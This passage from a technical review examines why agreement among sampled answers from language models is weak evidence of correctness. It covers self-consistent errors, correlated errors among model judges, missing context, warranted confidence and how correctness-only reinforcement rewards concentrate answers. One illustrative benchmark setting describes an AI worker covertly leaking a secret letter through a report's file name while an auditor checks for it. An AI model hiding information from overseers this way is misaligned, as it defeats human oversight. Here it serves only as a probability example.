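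Average accuracy hides how many answers change when the options are reordered. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 right answers and gained 62, a net gain of six. Varying the order is a better test than repeating the same prompt, but answers that stayed the same in all eight orders were still frequently wrong.

These results weaken the first premise of the argument for agreement, that each sample is a separate attempt, because any bias the prompt triggers affects every sample.

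### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied complete agreement on a wrong answer. They call an error self-consistent if a model gives the wrong answer at temperature 0 and repeats it, in the same or other words, in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. The larger models therefore made fewer errors, but looked certain in a larger share of them.

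The researchers then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two question sets. For the second method, they asked the model whether its answer was true and measured the probability of "True". The last two rows show results for probes trained on one question set and tested on the other.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
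|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probes on two models combined | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three methods that need no training when errors varied, but no better than chance when errors were self-consistent. Its definition nearly guarantees the chance-level result, since no right answer can have lower entropy than a wrong one that every sample repeats. The other methods' decline is more informative. Even the probe, which doesn't use repeated samples, got worse, because self-consistent errors also look more like right answers in the model's internal activity.

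The last row of the table is a remedy that Tan and colleagues call a cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's internal activity estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. The final score combines the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × score from first model + λ × score from second model,

where λ is the weight that works best on a separate set of questions. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the first model's own activity added nothing. The method requires access to the internal activity of both models and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

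A model's accuracy also doesn't show whether its wrong answers agree with each other. In *From Sampling to Cognition* (2026), Li, He and colleagues call a model "stably wrong" on a question if all its samples give the same wrong answer, and "dispersed wrong" if they give different wrong answers. They distinguish the two by computing entropy over the wrong answers alone. They found both in ten samples per question from Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. The argument that agreement is evidence of correctness applies only when wrong answers are dispersed.

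### Long reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi, in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning changes how much a model's wrong answers vary. Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in other ways too, such as size and training data, so Althoubi used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose long reasoning phase users can switch on or off. The study also tested four other models and collected 74,944 samples in total, eight for each of 1,171 questions in each model setting.

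The study's main measure is the collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples on the same question give the same answer:

C = Σ n_a × (n_a − 1) / (n × (n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that give wrong answer a. If five wrong samples split four to one, C = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. It would be 0 if all five differed and 1 if all five matched. Unlike agreement, the index ignores right answers, so it tests the premise of scattered errors directly.

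Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons:

| Question set | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

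If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten showing a rise would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, and only six of the ten differences are clearly above zero on their own, so the evidence is that all ten go in the same direction. Option order can't explain the rise, because it was the same with reasoning on and off.

Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions where the model made at least two errors in both modes, because reasoning models might get the easier questions right and leave only errors on hard questions to compare. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.12. The contrast is between long and short reasoning, since the models wrote about 1,400 tokens per answer even with the reasoning phase off, and 6,300 with it on.

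On MATH-500, voting over eight samples still reduced the errors of the four reasoning models by about a quarter, the same share as for the four other models. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 percentage points in accuracy, against 3.5 for the others, but they were already about 96% accurate.

This is because reasoning has two opposite effects on voting. When at least half of the samples are right, the right answer almost always wins the vote, so the spread of wrong answers matters mainly on questions where fewer than half are right. Reasoning cut the share of such questions from 37% to 14% on average, but voting appears to do worse on those that remain. When at least one sample was right but most were wrong, the most common answer was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. There were too few of these questions to tell whether the difference is real.

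Reasoning also makes agreement a modestly worse confidence score. With reasoning on, agreement's AUROC for the 8B model was 0.92 on MATH-500 and 0.81 on the other four sets combined, compared with 0.95 and 0.87 with reasoning off. The difference was in the same direction for the 32B model, but the pattern did not hold on every question set. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by other confidence measures, such as token probability. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set clearly beat a plain vote.

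Part of agreement's weakness on multiple-choice questions comes from lucky guesses, which no measure of confidence can tell from unlucky ones. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a probability c of guessing right. If its accuracy is a, then K = (a − c) / (1 − c), and the highest possible AUROC is

(K + ½ × (1 − K) × c) / a.

Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of the GPQA questions correctly, so the highest AUROC its agreement could reach is 0.735. Its actual AUROC of 0.605 is still weak, but less so than a comparison with a perfect score of 1 would suggest.

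### Votes that lower accuracy on most questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, drawing 64 samples per question from each of two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Voting was less likely than a single sample to give the right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

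These results are compatible because voting slightly lowers accuracy on many questions and greatly raises it on a few. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.5, voting lowers accuracy by about 20 points. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and is the most likely answer, voting raises accuracy by almost 60 points. Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the Qwen result is the stronger evidence. Bahuguna predicted a rate of at least 33% for both models before analysing 151 of the questions, and both exceeded it.

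Agreement did not reveal which questions to vote on. The table shows how often the majority answer was right at each level of agreement.

| Agreement | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Bahuguna tested a rule that accepts the majority answer from eight samples if at least 75% of them agree, and otherwise takes a majority vote of 64 samples. With this rule, Qwen's accuracy was 36.8%, practically the same as when it always used 64 samples. Choosing the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy to roughly 44% to 46%, but that requires knowing the correct answers.

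Token probability did not help to choose between samples either. Even when a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, its chosen option was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the next most likely one. The model's reasoning had apparently fixed the answer before it wrote the option letter. When Bahuguna pooled all questions, token probability helped slightly to distinguish right from wrong answers, but it did not help among samples on the same question.

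In an early version of the paper, Bahuguna attributed these failures to a general mismatch between confidence and correctness, but later withdrew that explanation and now leaves the failure of agreement unexplained. Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates errors, but this can be only part of the explanation because Bahuguna's two models had no long reasoning mode.

### Independent samples can share a wrong preference

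Wrong samples could match because they depend on one another, or because each is independently likely to give the same wrong answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations using Ding's data and new samples from five open models.

They treated each batch of samples on a question as a run. To analyse a run whose majority answer was wrong, they used other runs on the same question to estimate the probabilities of the right answer and of each wrong one. They then simulated independent samples with those probabilities, kept the simulated runs whose majority answer was also wrong, and computed

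coverage = average agreement in simulated wrong runs / average agreement in real wrong runs.

A coverage of 1 means independent draws from a fixed set of preferences are enough to reproduce the agreement. A comparison simulation spread the errors evenly over the wrong answers.

For the GPT-4.1 models, assuming an even spread of wrong answers reproduced only 34% to 55% of the observed agreement. Using each question's own preferences raised this share to 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For the open models, using these preferences reproduced between 100% and 106% of the agreement in all ten combinations of model and question set. Values above 100% came from estimating the preferences from only a few runs.

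The open-model result is expected, because all runs on a question used the same prompt and temperature. The gap for GPT-4.1 may come from the course participants' different prompts. Letting preferences vary between runs more than closed the gap on AIME. The study can't distinguish the effect of different prompts from a real difference between the models.

The third premise, that wrong answers scatter, therefore fails most clearly. Independent samples can still match because the model favours one wrong answer to that question.

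The source of these preferences is less clear. Common misconceptions in the training data are one possible source, and GPQA includes wrong options written to be plausible. The theory by Nakkiran and colleagues offers no reassurance here, because the models in these studies are post-trained.

### Agreement between different models

If each model had its own mistaken preferences, comparing its answers with a second model's would reveal them. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

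Ding found more overlap on GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 in 10 of 15 cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 10 of 14 and Opus 4.7 in 6 of 12. The models would match by chance in about a third of cases, after allowing for each model's preference for certain answer positions, and the Opus result could still be chance. These results do not contradict Tan and colleagues, who measured overlap across all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model answered correctly.

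In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how often stronger models' consistent answers were wrong. Despite the title, they tested answers to finance questions, not the verdicts of AI judges. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each question, for example with reworded text or reordered options, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 were wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the rest. Consistency was thus a useful signal, but the consistent group included about 90% of all answers and so still contained 60% of the errors. In 77.7% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

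The two models shared 159 consistent errors, about 3.5 times the number expected if the models failed independently. The expected number does not account for questions that are hard for every model, which would produce overlap even without a common bias.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, allowed for difficulty when testing nine models from seven developers as judges. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

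effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, after adjusting for item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed. When all nine models gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Agreement among all nine models was still far better evidence than a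 single verdict, but much weaker than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

Letting models discuss their answers makes their agreement even less informative, because the votes are no longer separate attempts. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports this for a panel of AI models that debated its verdicts. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 items, but the vote was split on 16 of them, a sign of possible error. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 items and the panel was unanimous on all 22. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

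*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found a similar loss when three AI agents consulted on medical exam questions. When only one agent had the right answer beforehand, the final answer was wrong in 65% to 78% of cases. When the agents ended up unanimous, their agreement before the consultation still helped separate right from wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67. Keeping the initial votes would therefore preserve information about likely errors that the final vote lacks.

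## Missing context and the confidence it warrants

A model that knows enough can answer an exam question correctly because the question includes all the necessary context. But if a tenant asks how much notice a lease requires, the model may have only four pages of the lease, without the notice clause on page six. "30 days" could be the best guess from those four pages and still be wrong. How far to trust that answer depends on what information the model lacks and how often such guesses are right.

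### Kinds of missing context

A model can lack information in several ways.

| What is missing | Example | What the model may know from training |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "How much notice must my landlord give?", with no lease attached | Common notice periods, but not this one |
| What a word refers to | "Who won the final?" | Who won many finals, but not which one the user means |
| A true premise | "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" | That she won only two |
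| A recent change | "Who is the prime minister?", asked after an election | The previous prime minister |
| Part of a document | A lease that stops after page four | Common notice periods, but not the missing text |

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses similar categories in 20 question sets that test whether models decline to answer when they should. Missing context is common in ordinary questions. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries, and *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in a set of real Google queries are ambiguous in similar ways. Truncation of a document is especially hard to notice, because the model has several pages of relevant text and may have no sign that more existed.

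Information missing from the prompt may still be in the model's training data. A model can usually name Marie Curie's country of birth without a passage about her. Removing a passage therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer, and a researcher studying missing information has to check that the model can't recall it. The tenant's notice period is almost certainly missing from both the prompt and the training data. An out-of-date fact is a harder case, because the model remembers an answer and nothing in the prompt shows that the fact has changed.

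### Warranted confidence

The warranted confidence in an answer is the probability that it is right given only what the model has, averaged over a stated population of cases. If v is the information the model has and h stands for the possible contents of the missing part, then

warranted confidence in answer a = Σ P(h | v) × c(a, h), summed over all h,

where c(a, h) is 1 if a is right when the missing part is h, and 0 if it isn't.

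Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it with a hand. The result is fixed, but over all such tosses "heads" is right half the time, so that answer warrants a confidence of 0.5. Someone who peeks under the hand is entitled to a confidence of 1. A model that answers "heads" in all ten samples without seeing the coin has an agreement of 1.0, but its warranted confidence is still 0.5.

Suppose a doctor describes a patient's symptoms to a model but leaves out the result of the test that would distinguish condition A from condition B. The table gives made-up numbers for three populations the patient might belong to.

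| Population | Patients | With condition A | Warranted confidence in "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with these symptoms | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 |
| Those whose doctor ordered the test | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Those referred to a specialist clinic | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |

In the first row, high confidence is justified even though the decisive fact is missing, because A is so common. Confidence is lower in the second row because doctors order the test mainly when they suspect B. If the prompt mentions that a test took place, 0.60 is the better figure, even if the result is unknown. At the specialist clinic, B is the better answer. The symptoms are the same in all three rows, so the confidence they warrant depends on the population.

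The definition also covers the other kinds of missing context. If 70% of the people who ask "Who won the final?" this week mean the same football match, and its winner won none of the other finals people might mean, then naming that team warrants a confidence of 0.7, even if the model knows every result. If the question is when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, no date warrants any confidence, because she won only two.

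For real questions, the probabilities in the formula are rarely known. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating cases. It specifies how often each combination of facts occurs, uses a fixed rule to determine the outcome, and gives the model a memo that omits some of the facts. The exact probability of an outcome is the share of combinations fitting the memo that produce it, weighted by how often each combination occurs.

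In one of their three settings, an auditor checks whether an AI worker leaked a secret letter by writing it at a fixed position in a report's file name. Half of the workers do this. If the auditor has narrowed the secret down to m letters, and the letter at that position is one of them, then

P(leak) = 26 / (26 + m).

This probability is 0.96 if the auditor knows the exact letter and 0.76 if there are eight candidates. If the letter in the file name isn't among the candidates, the probability is 0, and the auditor can be completely confident in answering "no leak" while still not knowing the secret. How much missing information matters therefore depends on the other evidence in the case.

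Warranted confidence is a stricter standard than calibration, because a model can be calibrated while giving every case the same score. In the peer-review setting, reviewers accept 24.1% of the simulated submissions, so a constant score of 0.241 would be calibrated, even though the exact probability of acceptance for one of the memos is 0.86.

Dai and colleagues measured the distance between the exact probabilities p* and a model's probabilities p with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

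KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y) × ln(p*(y) / p(y)), summed over the outcomes y.

The divergence is zero only if the reported probability matches the exact one. Reporting 0.5 when the exact probability is 0.86 gives a divergence of 0.29. A model can learn about the population from example memos with known outcomes, but in this test the examples didn't always help. In peer review, 50 examples reduced the average divergence of Jev, the commercial model mentioned earlier, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411.

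### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers traditionally distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and can't be reduced by further information, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each meaning a probability of 0.5, just as for the coin, but could find the right meaning in a dictionary.

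Missing context fits neither type neatly. The tenant's notice period isn't random, and reading page six would settle it. But researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. Training on other people's leases can teach a model how common each notice period is, which improves its estimate of the warranted confidence, but it can't supply the number in this lease. Kirchhof and colleagues make the same point about users who leave out information, a problem they say cannot be "trained away". The model can still ask the user for the missing information.

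They add that the label depends on what information the model can get. The uncertainty is irreducible given only the conversation so far, but reducible if the model may ask a follow-up question. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the uncertainty in vague medical questions, such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", as aleatoric and irreducible, yet they reduce it by asking the user for details. According to *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023), the traditional division mixes up where uncertainty comes from with whether anyone can reduce it.

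Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small example to prove that the usual definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and data can be collected in two places. Observations at the first place are fair coin flips independent of the bit, while observations at the second always equal the bit. The task is to predict an observation at the second place using training data only from the first. The uncertainty stays at ln 2 (about 0.69) regardless of the amount of training data, but a single observation from the second place reduces it to zero. Young therefore distinguishes three types of uncertainty.

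| Example | Young's term | Does more of the same training data help? | Does the right observation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin not yet tossed | Aleatoric | No | No |
| The meaning of "kichwa", for a model trained on text that includes Swahili | Sample-reducible epistemic | Yes | Yes |
| The notice period in the tenant's lease | Mechanism-reducible epistemic | No, once the model knows how common each period is | Yes |

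Young also proves that, under idealised training, separately trained models converge on the same probabilities in cases like the two-place example. Disagreement between models, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, then falls to zero even though the uncertainty remains.

### When the spread of answers stops signalling error

Agreement and response entropy both measure how much one model's answers vary. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that this variation is related to the model's error if every question has exactly one possible answer, but that this relationship no longer holds if several answers remain possible.

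They group answers by meaning and compare the true distribution p* over these groups with the model's distribution p. The model's expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

In this decomposition, H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The KL divergence is the model's own error and represents epistemic uncertainty. If only one answer is possible, H(p*) is zero and the KL divergence is −ln(p of the right answer).

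High response entropy then guarantees a substantial error. For example, if there are three possible answers and the entropy is at least 1.0, no answer can have a probability above 0.55, including the correct one.

Low entropy guarantees less, because a model may put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. Every such mistake adds a lot to the loss, however, so a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. Let γ be the lowest probability that the top answer can have when entropy is below the chosen threshold, and let q be the share of questions on which it is below. Then

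P(top answer is right, given low entropy) ≥ 1 − average loss / (q × −ln(1 − γ)).

If γ is 0.95, q is 1 and the average loss is 0.1, at least 97% of the top answers are right.

Missing context weakens this guarantee by raising the average loss. Suppose the missing page gives 30 days in 60% of leases like the tenant's and 60 days in the other 40%, and a model always gives "30" a probability of 0.95. Its average loss is 1.23, so the formula guarantees only that at least 59% of its answers are right. The true figure is 60%, the same as the share of 30-day leases, so the model's low entropy has not made its answers more accurate.

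That calculation treats each lease as having one right answer. We could instead treat both periods as possible given the visible pages, which makes H(p*) greater than zero. Tomov and colleagues prove that, in this case, no formula based only on the model's distribution p can determine its error. Whatever p is, the true distribution might equal it, making the error zero, or the truth might be the answer to which p gives the lowest probability, making the error at least ln K, where K is the number of possible answers. If a model gives "30" a probability of 0.95 and "60" a probability of 0.05, its error could be 0 or 3.0, and ten identical replies are compatible with both.

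Tomov and colleagues consider only questions that remain ambiguous even after clarification, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. But their proof doesn't depend on why several answers are possible, so it also applies to the lease if the model has to answer without asking for clarification. The proof rules out a guarantee that entropy will work, but only experiments can show how badly it performs on typical questions.

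They estimated p* for two sets of questions with several answers each by counting the Wikipedia passages that support each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", 188 passages support Elsa and 91 support Anna, so p* is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. They tested base and post-trained versions of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the probability that a measure ranks a question with a larger error above one with a smaller error, where 0.5 is chance. Each range spans the results for the different models.

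| Measure | TriviaQA (one answer) | AmbigQA (2,553 questions) | MAQA (468 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Neural probe on internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

The measures did worst on MAQA, where the true answers were most spread out. On the most ambiguous questions, many measures ranked errors worse than chance, because a model that matches a widely spread distribution of true answers, p*, must have high entropy. Post-trained models had almost no entropy on most questions, even those with several answers.

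These results probably overstate the problem for missing context, because "error" here means distance from Wikipedia's frequencies. A model that always answers "oxygen" when asked for one component of the fire triangle is right every time but is scored as having a large error. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced one of the two question sets, found that AUROC fell much less on ambiguous questions than on questions with several right answers. The fall was smaller because most ambiguous questions call for a single answer, as the tenant's question does.

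### Using ambiguity to predict errors

If entropy means different things on ambiguous and unambiguous questions, an estimate of ambiguity should make it more useful. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this idea. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous, along with two error predictors, one for each kind of question, and combined them:

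predicted error = (1 − a) × unambiguous predictor + a × ambiguous predictor.

The table shows results for Qwen3 14B. The score runs from 0 for discarding answers at random to 1 for discarding the wrong ones first, as in the beam-search tests. The last column uses human or AI labels of ambiguity instead of the classifier's estimate.

| Input to the error predictor | Question set | No ambiguity signal | Estimated ambiguity | Labelled ambiguity |
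|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Six uncertainty measures | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Six uncertainty measures | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The signal helped in every row, but the gain was small once the predictor had all six measures. With semantic entropy alone, the estimates worked better than the labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a graded probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The classifier's estimate may also bring in information from other measures, in which case part of the gain has little to do with ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they report results on, which may inflate the scores.

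These findings don't contradict the proof by Tomov and colleagues, because the predictors learn from questions with known answers and so use more than the model's distribution. But the findings depend on what counts as correct. A model asked how many levels Pac-Man has might answer 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% probability of error, and adding the ambiguity signal reduced the estimate to almost zero, because the researchers accept either answer. But only one notice period is right for the tenant, so a sign that several are possible should lower confidence in "30 days".

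## Why a model that lacks the information can keep giving the same answer

A model can give the same best guess in all ten samples even if the tenant's four pages are compatible with several notice periods. Whether this happens depends on how developers trained the model, on the temperature, and on whether the question has a familiar answer that is wrong in this case.

### Two models with the same best guess

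Suppose that, given a model's input, answer A is right in 60% of cases, B in 30% and C in 10%. In the lease example, A, B and C could be 30, 60 and 90 days, and the cases would be all leases whose first four pages look like the tenant's. Two models have learned these shares. One, the proportional model, samples A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the other, the fixed model, always answers A.

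With enough samples, A is the majority answer for both models, so both are right 60% of the time. The proportional model has an agreement of 0.6, which matches its accuracy and equals the warranted confidence. The fixed model has an agreement of 1.0. A single sample from the proportional model is right less often than its majority answer, because the model has to pick the answer that fits the case:

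0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

| Model | Agreement | Majority answer right | Single sample right | Response entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, temperature 1 | 0.60 | 60% | 46% | 0.90 |
| Proportional, temperature 0.7 | 0.69 | 60% | 50% | 0.76 |
| Fixed | 1.00 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A model that had read the missing page would also have an agreement of 1.0, and it would be right every time. The tenant couldn't tell from ten identical answers whether they came from this model or the fixed one.

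The second row shows the effect of temperature alone. At 0.7, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, so agreement overstates accuracy by nine points even though the model's probabilities matched the true shares before temperature was applied. Even with this sharpening, all ten samples are A only 2.4% of the time. A model that gives ten identical answers at temperature 0.7 or above therefore probably had most of its probability on one answer before sharpening.

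### Why a reward for correct answers favours the fixed model

Developers often post-train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes many answers, a program checks each one, and training makes the rewarded outputs more probable. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model gives A, B and C the probabilities q_A, q_B and q_C, then

expected reward = 0.6 × q_A + 0.3 × q_B + 0.1 × q_C.

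The proportional model gets an average reward of 0.46 and the fixed model gets 0.60. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so each percentage point moved from B to A adds 0.003, no matter how much A already has. The reward is therefore highest at q_A = 1, however small A's lead is. If the three answers were right in 34%, 33% and 33% of cases, always answering A would still give the highest expected reward, with an agreement of 1.0 and an accuracy of 34%.

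Training approaches this maximum in small steps. The model computes a score z_k for each answer k and converts the scores into probabilities. If p_k is how often answer k is right and R is the current expected reward, the slope of the reward with respect to each score is

∂R/∂z_k = q_k × (p_k − R).

For the proportional model, R is 0.46 and the slopes are +0.084 for A, −0.048 for B and −0.036 for C. A step along these slopes makes A more probable and B and C less probable. This raises R, and the next step goes in the same direction. An answer gains probability only if it is right more often than the model's current average, R, so B keeps losing probability even though it is right in 30% of cases.

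The training loss for base models favours the proportional model instead. In this example the loss is −Σ p_k × ln(q_k), where p_k is the share of cases in which answer k is right and q_k is the probability the model gives it. The loss is 0.90 for the proportional model and infinite for the fixed one, because the fixed model gives zero probability to answers that are right in 40% of cases.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, similarly prove that, for a single prompt, the optimum puts all the probability on one correct response unless training also encourages varied output. This is too strong when several responses are correct, because the reward depends only on their total probability and not on how the model divides it among them (*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, 2026). A model asked to name one princess in *Frozen* earns the same reward whether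 it always says "Elsa" or alternates between "Elsa" and "Anna". When a missing fact decides the answer, there is usually no such tie, because one answer is right more often than the others.

The derivation describes the end point of training on many cases that look alike to the model. Real training stops earlier, and many training problems include all the information needed to answer them. Ma and colleagues argue that the concentration on one answer still carries over to similar inputs, because a model's scores change gradually as the input changes, while the right answer can change abruptly. For example, deleting the page with the notice clause changes the right answer abruptly but may change the scores only slightly.

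Experimental results are consistent with this argument. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness alone, its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This shows that the reward concentrates a model's output. It does not show how such a model responds when information is missing, because the problems were complete.

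In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested models on HotPotQA, where each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs and left eight irrelevant ones. A Qwen3 8B model trained with a correctness reward answered 19% of the questions correctly. Three samples from it contained about 1.8 different answers on average, and the researchers report that it kept repeating one dominant answer. Another version, trained to list three different candidates in one reply, found the right answer more often, so the first version was leaving out plausible alternatives when it repeated itself.

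Even so, the repetition was far from total, since a model that always repeated itself would give only one answer. Puri and colleagues don't report how varied the model's single answers were before the reward training, so we can't tell from their results how much of the repetition the reward caused.

### A standard from the statistics of missing data

Statisticians have long faced the same choice between a best guess and a spread of possible values. Suppose a health survey lacks some people's body mass index. Filling each gap with the average for similar people gives good individual guesses, but it removes natural variation and so underestimates how many people are obese. Multiple imputation instead fills each gap several times with random draws from the plausible values and analyses each completed data set separately. The variation among the results measures the uncertainty that the gaps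 cause.

The statistician van Buuren (2026) applies this standard to language models in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*. Each sampled answer counts as one way of filling in the missing context, and response entropy measures how much the answers vary. A model meets the standard if its uncertainty grows as it loses information. The proportional model meets it, but the fixed model fails, like the survey analyst who fills every gap with an average.

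The standard can hold only on average, because a single new fact may rightly make a model less certain, as the doctor's decision to order a test did in the earlier patient example.

Van Buuren tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 400 passages from SQuAD with one question each. The model saw the whole passage, only the first half, 30% or 10% of it, or no passage at all. It answered each version ten times at temperature 0.7, in one to three words. The results are grouped by what happened when the model saw no passage. In the first three rows of the table, the model was always right when it had the full passage.

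| Group | Answers without the passage | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Always the same, right | 54 (13.5%) | Which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50? "Denver Broncos" |
| Biased | Always the same, wrong | 41 (10.2%) | What does AFC stand for? "Asian Football Confederation" |
| Uncertain | Varied | 175 (43.8%) | What was the theme of Super Bowl 50? Several invented slogans |
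| Other | – | 130 (32.5%) | – |

The passage about the Super Bowl makes clear that AFC means American Football Conference. Without that passage, Asian Football Confederation is a sensible reading, and for some groups of users it would be the right one. The model's error is giving the same answer every time (an agreement of 1.0) to a question with at least two common answers.

Varied answers were much more common than repeated wrong ones, so variation was often a sign that this model lacked information. But unanimous answers were only weak evidence of correctness. In the first two groups combined, the model gave ten matching answers without the passage on 95 questions, and was wrong on 41 of them (43%). An agreement of 1.0 therefore corresponded to an accuracy of 57%, close to the fixed model's 60%. This covers only questions the model could answer with the passage, and the rate for other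 questions may differ.

### What entropy adds to agreement

To measure how much a piece of context helps, van Buuren proposes the resolution ratio. If H₀ is the response entropy without context and H is the entropy with it, then

resolution ratio = (H₀ − H) / H₀,

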